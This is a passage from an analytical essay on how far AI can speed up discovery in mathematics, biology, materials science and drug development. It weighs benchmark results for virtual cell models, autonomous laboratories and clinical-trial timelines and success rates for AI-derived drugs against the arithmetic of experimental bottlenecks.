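Downloads are an imperfect measure of value because companies also write software for their own use. METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic roughly doubled suggests that faster coding can improve the final product when a company knows what it wants and can measure it, but most software companies have no equivalent of a benchmark score to raise.

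### Whether phase one is on schedule

Whether mathematics counts as solved depends on what "solved" means. Checking proofs is already cheap. One independent checker verified the Riemann proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, or about 37 thread-hours, which would cost a few dollars to rent. A proof of that size contains many thousands of smaller theorems, so the cost per theorem is far below the cents that *Solve Everything* predicted for 2026. This is one of the roadmap's most accurate predictions.

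Wissner-Gross's own test on the podcast was whether more computing power produces more solutions. Mathematics now meets that test for many problems, as the 722 manuscripts show, but not for all. Astra left 66 of Epoch's 68 Erdős problems unsolved, and the second half of the Yang–Mills problem is still open.

Mathematics isn't solved by the tap-water standard, and probably won't be by the end of 2027. People can trust that tap water matches its description, but a mathematician who downloads an AI proof may find that the code doesn't match the paper. Better habits could fix that fairly soon. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Understanding the proofs will take longer because people have to do it.

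Software is further behind by all of these standards. More computing power produces more code, but the download figures are little evidence that it produces more of what users want. Formal verification could become routine for encryption and operating systems by the end of 2027 and still not be used for most other programs.

### Where no automatic check exists

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI would be able to prove theorems nobody had proved. Models can now do that, which is good evidence for that part of his forecast. They can also sustain very long arguments, which should help in any science. Their success also supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that mathematics could make up for slower fields.

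Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that the cures will follow. The method that worked there was to make many attempts and have a computer reject the bad ones. If each of the 5,000 attempts in the earlier example needed a one-week experiment on cells, a single team running them one at a time would take 96 years. A large laboratory could run hundreds at once, but each would still cost money and some would give misleading results.

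The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test support this caution, because no program could have detected that the agents were dropping their hypotheses too early. AI researchers can at least rerun an experiment within hours, which biologists usually can't.

Fields with a good simulator fall in between. Chip designers, for example, can test a circuit in software before anyone manufactures it, so AI could probably improve circuits by trial and error much as it does proofs. Biologists would need an accurate virtual cell to work that way.

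## How far experiments limit the speed of discovery

Biologists can't discard failed ideas as easily as mathematicians using Lean can discard failed proofs. How much this slows them depends on how long they wait for each experiment's results and how many experiments must be done one after another.

### The slow part sets the ceiling

Suppose AI speeds up a share $p$ of a project's time by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

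$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. Suppose a ten-month project consists of nine months of reading, planning and analysis and one month of waiting for cells to grow. AI that works 100 times as fast would cut the nine months to under three days, but growing the cells would still take a month, so the project would finish about 9.2 times as fast. If three of the ten months were spent waiting, the project would take at least three months even with infinitely fast AI, so it could finish at most about 3.3 times as fast.

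| Share of time that is irreducible waiting | Gain if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Gain if the rest goes 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 30% row, making the AI another ten times faster adds very little. Halving the wait would help much more, since it would raise the maximum speedup from 3.3 to 6.7 times.

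McCarty points out that even a 10% improvement in a common method such as DNA cloning could save millions of hours a year, because the United States has more than 500,000 life scientists. But if cloning takes a fifth of the time in a project, the same improvement would shorten that project by only about 2%.

### Chains and parallel work

Laboratories can also make more discoveries by running more projects at once, but each discovery still takes at least as long as the steps that must be done in order. Suppose a cure requires ten steps, each takes a year, and none can start until the previous one is finished. The cure takes ten years however many researchers work on it. If work began when powerful AI arrived in 2028, and the AI couldn't shorten the steps, the cure would arrive in 2038.

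Researchers can sometimes shorten a chain by guessing. If a step has ten plausible outcomes and each calls for a different next experiment, they can run all ten alongside the first one and ignore nine of the results. That saves a year but takes ten times the work. Guessing through all ten steps at once would take more than a billion experiments. Guessing also fails whenever a step needs something physical from the one before, such as a new strain of mice.

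One of the Genesis Mission's challenges involves both kinds of work. The U.S. Department of Energy wants autonomous laboratories to screen common chemicals for biological effects, since tens of thousands are in commercial use with little human safety data. Almost all of these tests can run in parallel, so ten times as many robots could finish them in about a tenth of the time. But officials also want to know which exposures in early life cause disease later, and a child born in 2027 won't turn 40 until 2067. Old health records can help with chemicals that people encountered decades ago, but not with new ones.

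Optimists and skeptics can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much of science consists of chains. Amodei's tenfold speedup assumes that many major discoveries are independent of one another, while McCarty thinks better measuring tools have to come first, which would put a chain at the start of almost everything.

The discoveries behind CRISPR gene editing came one after another over 25 years, whereas most of the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from came from separate projects. Neither side of the debate has a good count of how common each pattern is. Historians could make one by tracing the longest sequence of experiments behind each important medicine, leaving out any that could have started earlier. Amodei's forecast would look easily achievable if the typical sequence had three year-long steps, but with fifteen it would depend on making each step much shorter.

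The roadmaps rely on two inventions: virtual cells, which would replace some experiments with calculations, and autonomous laboratories, which would run the others with less delay.

### What virtual cells learn from

Eric Xing, co-founder of a virtual cell company, imagines doctors testing drugs on a simulation of the patient's own cells, according to Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

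Existing models are much narrower. Most predict only how the activity of a cell's genes will change after a "perturbation", such as a drug or the loss of a gene. The most useful training data come from an experiment called Perturb-seq. Biologists use a form of CRISPR to turn down one gene in a batch of cells, then measure the RNA in each cell to see which other genes have become more or less active. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of genes. For a 2025 contest, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, tested 300 genes in embryonic stem cells, using about 1,000 cells for each gene, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

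To score a model, researchers withhold some experimental results from it and compare its predictions with them. They also compare the model with a baseline, a crude rule that any worthwhile model should beat.

The crude rules have been surprisingly hard to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, most of which had learned from very large collections of cell data. One of their tests used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models saw the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the other pairs. The baseline just added the two single effects together:

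$$\hat{y}^{AB} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the cells' gene activity after a change to gene A or gene B alone, and $y^\varnothing$ is the activity in untreated cells. If changing A raises another gene's activity by 2 units and changing B raises it by 1, the rule predicts that changing both will raise it by 3. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule.

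The rule does well because most effects simply add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at about 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, and only 5,035 (4%) clearly differed from the sum. Those exceptions are the main reason to want a more complex model, but the models tested were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

In another test, the models predicted the effects of turning down genes whose perturbations were not in their training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average response in that data. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Data from undisturbed cells, which foundation models use in huge quantities, helped only slightly.

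Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, so a simple mistake is less likely. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. *Systema*, a comparison across ten datasets, also found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods. The deep learning models do better in some newer tests, depending on how success is measured. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

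### The best results of 2026

Arc's contests show some progress since then, but also how hard that progress is to measure. In 2025, the entries didn't consistently beat naive baselines on all three of the contest's measures. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on one measure, the average error across all genes, and the rules didn't penalize this. One team also showed that a model could improve its score on another measure by exaggerating its predictions.

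Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) introduced a six-part score and a harder task, in which teams had to predict how turning down genes would affect cell lines they had seen only in their undisturbed state. This task is closer to what biologists need, because many cells that matter in disease are too rare or fragile to experiment on.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition in November with a score of 0.4399, according to *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. The score combines several measures, so 0.44 doesn't mean 44% of the predictions were right.

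The top five teams all started with results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them to suit the new cells. Public data from a single leukaemia cell line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes. This method is sensible, but it means the models mainly transfer the results of past experiments. DeepTech深科技 reports that Arc, in its own analysis, found two large errors in leading models during the validation round.

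| | Measured in real cells | Predicted by leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses in different cell types | 0.55 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Genes that change significantly when one gene is turned down | 22 to 44 | About 500 (Illumina), 122 to 136 (Xaira) |

Illumina's predictions, which it called "highly accurate" in a press release, were the most accurate in the contest, but a biologist who followed up 500 predicted changes when at most 44 were real would find that more than nine in ten were false leads. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that models don't yet add much to what biologists could learn by looking up measurements from another cell line. In the same month, *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) described a linear model that takes at most minutes to fit on an ordinary processor and predicts responses in unseen cell lines better than State, Arc's deep learning model.

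The best result for deep learning came on 1 December in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google DeepMind model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. The developers trained it to predict how a cell's response would differ from the average one, so it couldn't do well by repeating the average. It recovered 49% of the signal they considered achievable, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage. The paper's claim of "nearly 50% more" signal than a simple average refers to this increase from 33% to 49%. These are the developers' own figures, and the model still misses just over half of the achievable signal.

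Wang and colleagues also used the model to look for compounds that could help CAR-T cells attack thyroid cancer. CAR-T cells can attack a tumour only if its cells display a protein they recognize, and some thyroid cancers display too little of one such protein. The model searched 15,000 compounds for any that would increase this protein. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds it selected did so and helped the CAR-T cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines.

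A laboratory that tested only the 100 most promising of the 15,000 compounds would do less than 1% of the work of a full screen. But compounds can be screened in parallel, and a robotic laboratory might test all of them in a few weeks. The model therefore saves more money than time, and the follow-up experiments on the best compounds take as long as before.

Better data may be the quickest way to improve cell models, and plenty of money is available for it. In October, the non-profit Biohub announced commitments of almost $2 billion for data and modelling, and Arc plans more than a billion cell experiments. The new data may improve accuracy less than the funders hope. Cellular Intelligence, a company with its own cell model, announced a journal paper showing that measurement noise limits how much such models can learn. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a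 cell, and measuring more cells in the same way may not solve this problem. Andrea Califano, who directs Biohub's New York branch, told the New York Times that AI would revolutionize biology but that the field was full of exaggerated promises.

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis's roadmap depends on having the virtual cell between 2028 and 2031. Given the progress since 2025, models could plausibly be good enough by then to replace some gene-activity experiments. A model of everything a cell does is much further off, because nearly all the training data are snapshots of RNA. In *How did we get a regression model to the top*, Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 contest, calls RNA measurements "only a fingerprint" of the cell's internal state.

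### Laboratories that run themselves

In autonomous laboratories, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot search this way for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments, about 86 a day, and found mixtures six times as active as those it had started with.

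OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger biological example in February 2026. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein without living cells. People still had to handle the chemicals. The project reduced the cost of the protein by 40%. It took six successive rounds, with an average of about 6,000 experiments running in parallel in each.

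Both projects suited robots well because each repeated one procedure many times and had a clear number to improve. The robots would probably have missed a problem like Sam Rodriques's leaking gasket.

Robots can also finish a chain of experiments sooner by working at night and at weekends. Suppose each round of a chemistry experiment takes six hours. A researcher who starts one every weekday morning completes five a week, while a robot that starts each round as soon as the last one ends completes 28. But if cells have to grow for five days in each round, the researcher completes one a week and the robot 1.4. Autonomous laboratories should therefore speed up much of chemistry more than most work on human cells.

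AI can also shorten delays between experiments without controlling any robots. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed a chemical sample in under 25 minutes, whereas the laboratory's own report came four days after the first measurement. Such an analysis takes a chemist only 30 minutes to an hour, so most of the four days was presumably spent waiting for someone to do it. The comparison comes from Anthropic, and no outside reviewers have checked it.

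The Energy Department also expects automation to make experiments more repeatable, which could matter as much as speed. The two researchers who came second in Arc's contest combined 222 datasets from 128 studies, and they worked hard to reconcile differences in laboratory methods and even gene names. Robots that followed the same procedure everywhere would produce much better data for a virtual cell.

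### New materials, made and used

Materials scientists have already found that large automated discoveries are hard to judge. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to be worth making. On the same day, researchers in Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. They reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted in 17 days.

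Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns. Many of the products were probably known compounds whose metal atoms are mixed at random, but the A-Lab had identified them as new compounds with the atoms in a regular order. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that people could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

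GNoME drew objections about usefulness as well as novelty. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed its list of predicted compounds and found "scant evidence" of any that were new, credible and useful. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use in products. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which suggests that its predictions of stability are often right, but many stable crystals have no practical use.

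Later projects looked for materials suited to a particular use. In January 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that AI had helped them narrow 32 million possible battery materials to 18. They made one, put it in a working test battery, and estimated that it could cut lithium use by up to 70%. A year later Microsoft reported that it had used its MatterGen model to design a compound with a chosen stiffness. Chemists made the compound, and its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. Neither announcement described a product for sale. Before selling a new battery, a company also has to test how the material ages, and faster discovery doesn't shorten that test.

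Evidence on whether AI leads to more products is scarce, and the most striking figures proved unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company who used AI discovered 44% more materials and that product innovation rose by 17%. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research.

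### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed that one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria, was next to a series of short DNA repeats and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so it might lead to a new gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART but doesn't know what it does. Its human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

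Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but hadn't published. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said they had regularly used Claude during the last three of those years and had shared key findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

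NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges earlier researchers identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for recognizing the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had found the repeats more than a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called the two results "essentially the same finding".

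If both accounts are true, the Copenhagen group found the pattern first and Claude later found it independently. That would still be good evidence of Claude's ability, since a system that can find what experts found can probably find things they missed. The evidence is much weaker if Mestre's findings reached the model. Outsiders could test this by running the same search with another company's model that was fully trained before Anthropic's announcement and that the Copenhagen group had never used. If that model also picked out the repeats, Claude probably didn't need Mestre's findings.

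Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for the search that Claude finished in 21 hours. If an expert took six weeks, and the whole project, from the search to a working gene-editing tool, took two years, Claude would make the search 48 times as fast but shorten the project by only about 6%. People have to run experiments to show that a tool can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that Claude's results were interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing".

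### The result that would replace an experiment

Arc calls its goal a Turing test for virtual cells, which a model passes if it can stand in for a real Perturb-seq experiment. The model has to be as good as a second run of the same experiment, not just better than a crude baseline.

For a fair test, the developers would publish their predictions before anyone did the laboratory work. The predictions might cover 300 genes in several types of cell unlike any in the training data. These cells would need to be chosen carefully, because a new cell line can closely resemble one that the model was trained on. *VCBench* (2026), a set of tests for virtual cells, measures that resemblance. Two laboratories would then run the experiment separately, and their results would differ a little. If the model's predictions matched each laboratory's results as closely as the two sets of results matched each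 other, biologists would lose little by using the model instead of running the experiment.

The score should count only responses specific to each cell type, because biologists can already look up the shared responses in older experiments. The best models of 2026 would fail by this measure because they predict responses that are too similar across cell types.

The predictions should also lead to decisions as good as those based on the real screen. Turbine argues for judging virtual cells by the task people want them for. Biologists could use only the model to choose 20 genes to pursue and only the real screen to choose another 20, then test all of them in the laboratory. If the model's choices held up as often as the screen's, and did so again for other diseases, biologists could stop running that kind of screen. They would still need experiments to find out what a drug does in a whole animal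 or a patient.

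## From a designed molecule to an approved medicine

Testing a drug in patients takes longer than any other part of making a medicine, and AI has changed that part least. Any forecast of cures by 2035 therefore depends on how quickly new drugs get through trials and how many fail.

### Where AI saves time

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that a drug could act on to treat a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and choose one version as the candidate. The candidate then goes through safety tests in animals, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review.

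The table's figures for the three phases come from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Alex Zhavoronkov, founder of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, gave the discovery times in City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026).

| Stage | What it settles | Usual length | Share that move on | Time saved by AI |
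|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which target to act on, and with what molecule | About 4.5 years | – | Years |
| Animal tests | Whether people can safely try it | About a year | – | Little so far |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Safety and dose | Several months | 70% | Little so far |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Little so far |
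| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Whether it beats the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Little so far |
| Review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 8 to 12 months | Most | Little so far |

Zhavoronkov says AI and Chinese laboratories together can cut discovery to 9 to 12 months. He credits about two years of the saving to working in China, so AI itself shortens discovery from about two and a half years to one year or less. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, reports a larger saving in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*. Companies tell him that the work before trials used to take five to seven years and now takes less than two. Both men have AI businesses to promote, but even the smaller saving would be useful.

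The three pass rates multiply to about 6%, but Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development* puts the share of drugs that get through all the trials at one in ten. For cancer drugs it is below 5%, and the three phases take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The FDA's figures add up to a much shorter time, presumably in part because they leave out the gaps between trials.

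### A candidate chosen in January 2027

Suppose a company chooses a drug candidate in January 2027, after AI has saved most of the time it can. Animal tests take a year. If the three phases of clinical trials then take as long as the FDA's upper figures (one, two and four years) and the review takes another year, the drug is approved in January 2036.

AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first patient to American approval in about 32 months, between 2013 and 2015, one of the fastest times on record. The compound for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, was identified in 2020, and the FDA's decision is due in early 2027, about seven years later.

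| If the candidate moves as fast as | Approval |
|---|---|
| Osimertinib | Autumn 2030 |
| Zasocitinib | About 2034 |
| The FDA's upper figures | Early 2036 |
| The average cancer drug | Late 2039 |

So the likely date is around 2036, and the fastest plausible one is autumn 2030. Those are dates for a drug that succeeds, and most candidates don't. If a share $p$ of the candidates that enter trials win approval, a company needs $1/p$ of them on average for one success, which is 10 candidates at a 10% success rate and 5 at 20%. An average still leaves a lot to luck, because ten candidates with a 10% chance each would all fail about 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of at least one approval, the company needs

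$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

candidates, or 22 at a 10% success rate and 11 at 20%.

A higher success rate is worth more than a larger number of candidates, because each candidate needs patients for its trials. Vert warns that too many candidates will reach trials, and that companies already struggle to find enough participants. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares the situation to seven lanes of traffic merging into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as any other car. If AI produced five times as many candidates and the success rate stayed at 10%, companies would need about five times as many patients to test them all.

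### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that they found 75 compounds from AI-focused biotech companies that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase 1 results, 21 had succeeded (about 87%). Of the 10 with phase 2 results, 4 had succeeded (40%), which is normal for the industry.

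*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual explanation, which is that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule and phase 2 tests the idea behind it. AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but not yet at predicting whether blocking a particular protein will make a patient better. This explanation fits what biologists know about the limits of virtual cells, but ten drugs are too few to establish it. With four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

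The newest figures look better. In 2026, AI-focused biotechs had moved 45% of their drugs on from phase 2, against 29% for the whole industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, which adds that the data are limited. If that advantage is real, and so is the one in phase 1, where The Business Times' *AI for life science* gives a historical pass rate of about 52%, the overall success rate would rise from 10% to

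$$10\% \times \frac{87}{52} \times \frac{45}{29} \approx 26\%.$$

With only one of the two advantages, it would be 16 or 17%. The calculation also assumes that AI-derived drugs do as well as other drugs in phase 3, and nobody knows whether they do.

There are several reasons to discount these numbers. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies report many of the results themselves and use "AI-discovered" loosely. Many AI companies have also worked on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely however the molecule was designed. And advancing a drug beyond phase 2 is partly a business decision, since a small company with one promising drug has more reason to continue after a mediocre result than a large company with many.

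The failures so far are varied. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the treatment got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The developers of another drug, DSP-1181, dropped it despite its good safety record in phase 1.

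Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico, said in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, though he has every reason to claim one. He said this is mainly because too few of the drugs have finished late-stage trials. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told Feng that scientists have good computer models for atoms and proteins but not "for patients – for people".

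Choosing targets more carefully could improve the odds. Stanford researchers had AI agents catalogue about 50,000 past trials and found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if their target was concentrated in particular cell types and its gene behaved like an on-off switch (Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*). An increase of that size would raise a 10% success rate to about 15%. But the pattern comes from past trials, and nobody has yet used it to choose drugs and seen how they fared. Many diseases may also lack such a target.

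### Rentosertib's twelve weeks

Rentosertib, from Insilico, is the best test so far of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. It targets a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial. Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months.

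The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. It mainly tested safety, and compared three dosing schedules with a placebo over 12 weeks. Doctors also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*).

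Existing drugs for this disease only slow the decline, so a gain is remarkable. But each group had only about 18 patients, and results varied so much within groups that the 95% confidence intervals overlap (11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo). Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, did well in a phase 2 trial with 103 patients and 48 weeks of treatment, then failed in phase 3 in 2023.

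*Nature Medicine* published rentosertib's results in June 2025, and the first phase 3 patient took the drug 15 months later, in September 2026. The phase 3 trial will give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes Xu as expecting approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". Three years looks too short, because the trial's registry entry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Approval in China in the second half of 2030 would be a good outcome, and American approval would probably require trials outside China.

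### What counts as designed by AI

By October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. About 175 programmes for such drugs have entered human trials, according to The Business Times, which attributes the lack of approvals to timing. That explanation is mostly fair, because a candidate chosen in 2019 would not win approval until 2028 if development took as long as the FDA's upper figures.

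Three drugs with some claim to the label have either finished phase 3 or started it:

| Drug | Disease | Stage | What AI did | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA decision due early 2027 | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | TYK2, already known |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3, results late 2028 to early 2029 | Optimized an antibody | TSLP, already known |
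| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung fibrosis | Phase 3, results October 2029 | Chose the target and designed the molecule | TNIK, new |

Zasocitinib is likely to be the first approved, and journalists will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* already calls it AI-designed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, which chemists used long before the current generation of AI. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

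No agreed definition settles this. Under a strict one, AI must have both chosen the target and designed the molecule, and only rentosertib of these three would qualify. Nearly every new drug would meet a loose definition, since chemists now use machine learning routinely. Zasocitinib's approval would show that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target, but it would be little evidence that AI can find out what causes a disease, an ability the more ambitious roadmaps depend on.

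### Isomorphic's missing trials

Hassabis first expected Isomorphic Labs to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025. He has since said he "misspoke", and the date became the end of 2026. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that the company expected to request permission for its first trial and begin testing in people by then.

Isomorphic Labs had not announced a first patient in a clinical trial by 17 November 2026, when it reported raising $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Hassabis spoke then of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials", and the company described its positive results as preclinical. Unless it had already treated a patient without announcing it, it had about six weeks left to do so in 2026. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after applying before starting a trial, so Isomorphic would have had to apply by about 1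 December to treat a patient there that year.

Missing the date by a few months would matter little in itself, because drug companies often start trials late. It would matter more for Hassabis's plan to win over regulators with a dozen successful drugs, because each drug must complete every trial phase before it counts as a success. If Isomorphic's first patient took a drug in early 2027, approval would come in about 2035 at the pace of the FDA's upper figures, or in late 2029 if the drug moved as fast as osimertinib did.

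Investors don't seem worried. Jensen (2026) reported in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that Isomorphic's $5 billion round followed one of $2.1 billion in May, and that the two were the largest in biotech this year. The money should let the company run many trials at once, which improves its chance of at least one success but doesn't make any single trial faster.

### Would better drugs make trials short?

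Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs have weak effects, so researchers need many patients and a long time to tell whether a drug works. If AI designed drugs with large effects, he expects trials to go much faster, and he cites as an example the Covid-19 vaccines, which won approval in about nine months.

The statistics support the first part of his argument. Suppose a trial compares the share of patients who recover on a drug, $p_1$, with the share who recover on a placebo, $p_2$. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, each group needs roughly

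$$n \approx 10.5 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. In zasocitinib's two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 12% on the placebo. A difference that large needs only about ten patients in each group. If the drug had helped only 17%, each group would have needed more than 1,000.

Takeda tested zasocitinib in nearly 3,000 patients and followed some of them for a year, partly to check its safety. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people will miss it about 5% of the time, and a smaller trial will miss it more often. Regulators want that kind of assurance for a pill that people with a non-fatal skin disease may take for decades. The size of the benefit doesn't change how many people a company has to test to find a rare harm, although it can change how much harm regulators will accept.

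Osimertinib fits Amodei's argument better. It shrank tumours in about 60% of patients whose earlier treatment had stopped working. Lung tumours hardly ever shrink that much on their own, so the FDA didn't need a comparison group and based its first approval on about 400 patients. These patients were also likely to die soon without treatment, which made unknown long-term risks easier to accept. Another trial confirmed the benefit after the drug was on sale. AI that produced many drugs like this could shorten trials a great deal for advanced cancers and other severe diseases where patients visibly improve within weeks.

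The Covid vaccines were fast partly because they too had a large effect, and partly because the virus was spreading so quickly. About 43,000 people took part in the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Researchers waited until 170 of them had caught Covid, which took less than four months, then found that 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed more than three years, or ten times as many volunteers, however good the vaccine was.

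The approval was also provisional. American regulators authorized emergency use in December 2020 and gave full approval in August 2021. In between, doctors found that the vaccine occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men. This side effect was too rare for the trial to detect, since only about half of the 43,000 volunteers had received the vaccine. Doctors noticed it only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The benefits still clearly outweighed the risk, but regulators could accept the uncertainty about rare side effects because thousands of people were dying every day.

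### Ageing and prevention

Large effects do less to shorten a trial when the benefit takes years to appear. Suppose a drug completely prevents a disease that strikes 1% of untreated people a year. With 600 people on the drug and 600 on a placebo, researchers would expect six cases in the placebo group after one year and none in the drug group, which is just enough to be convincing. A larger trial could give an answer sooner. But if a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease only when people start taking it 15 years before their first symptoms, extra volunteers don't help, because nobody in the trial will benefit for 15 years.

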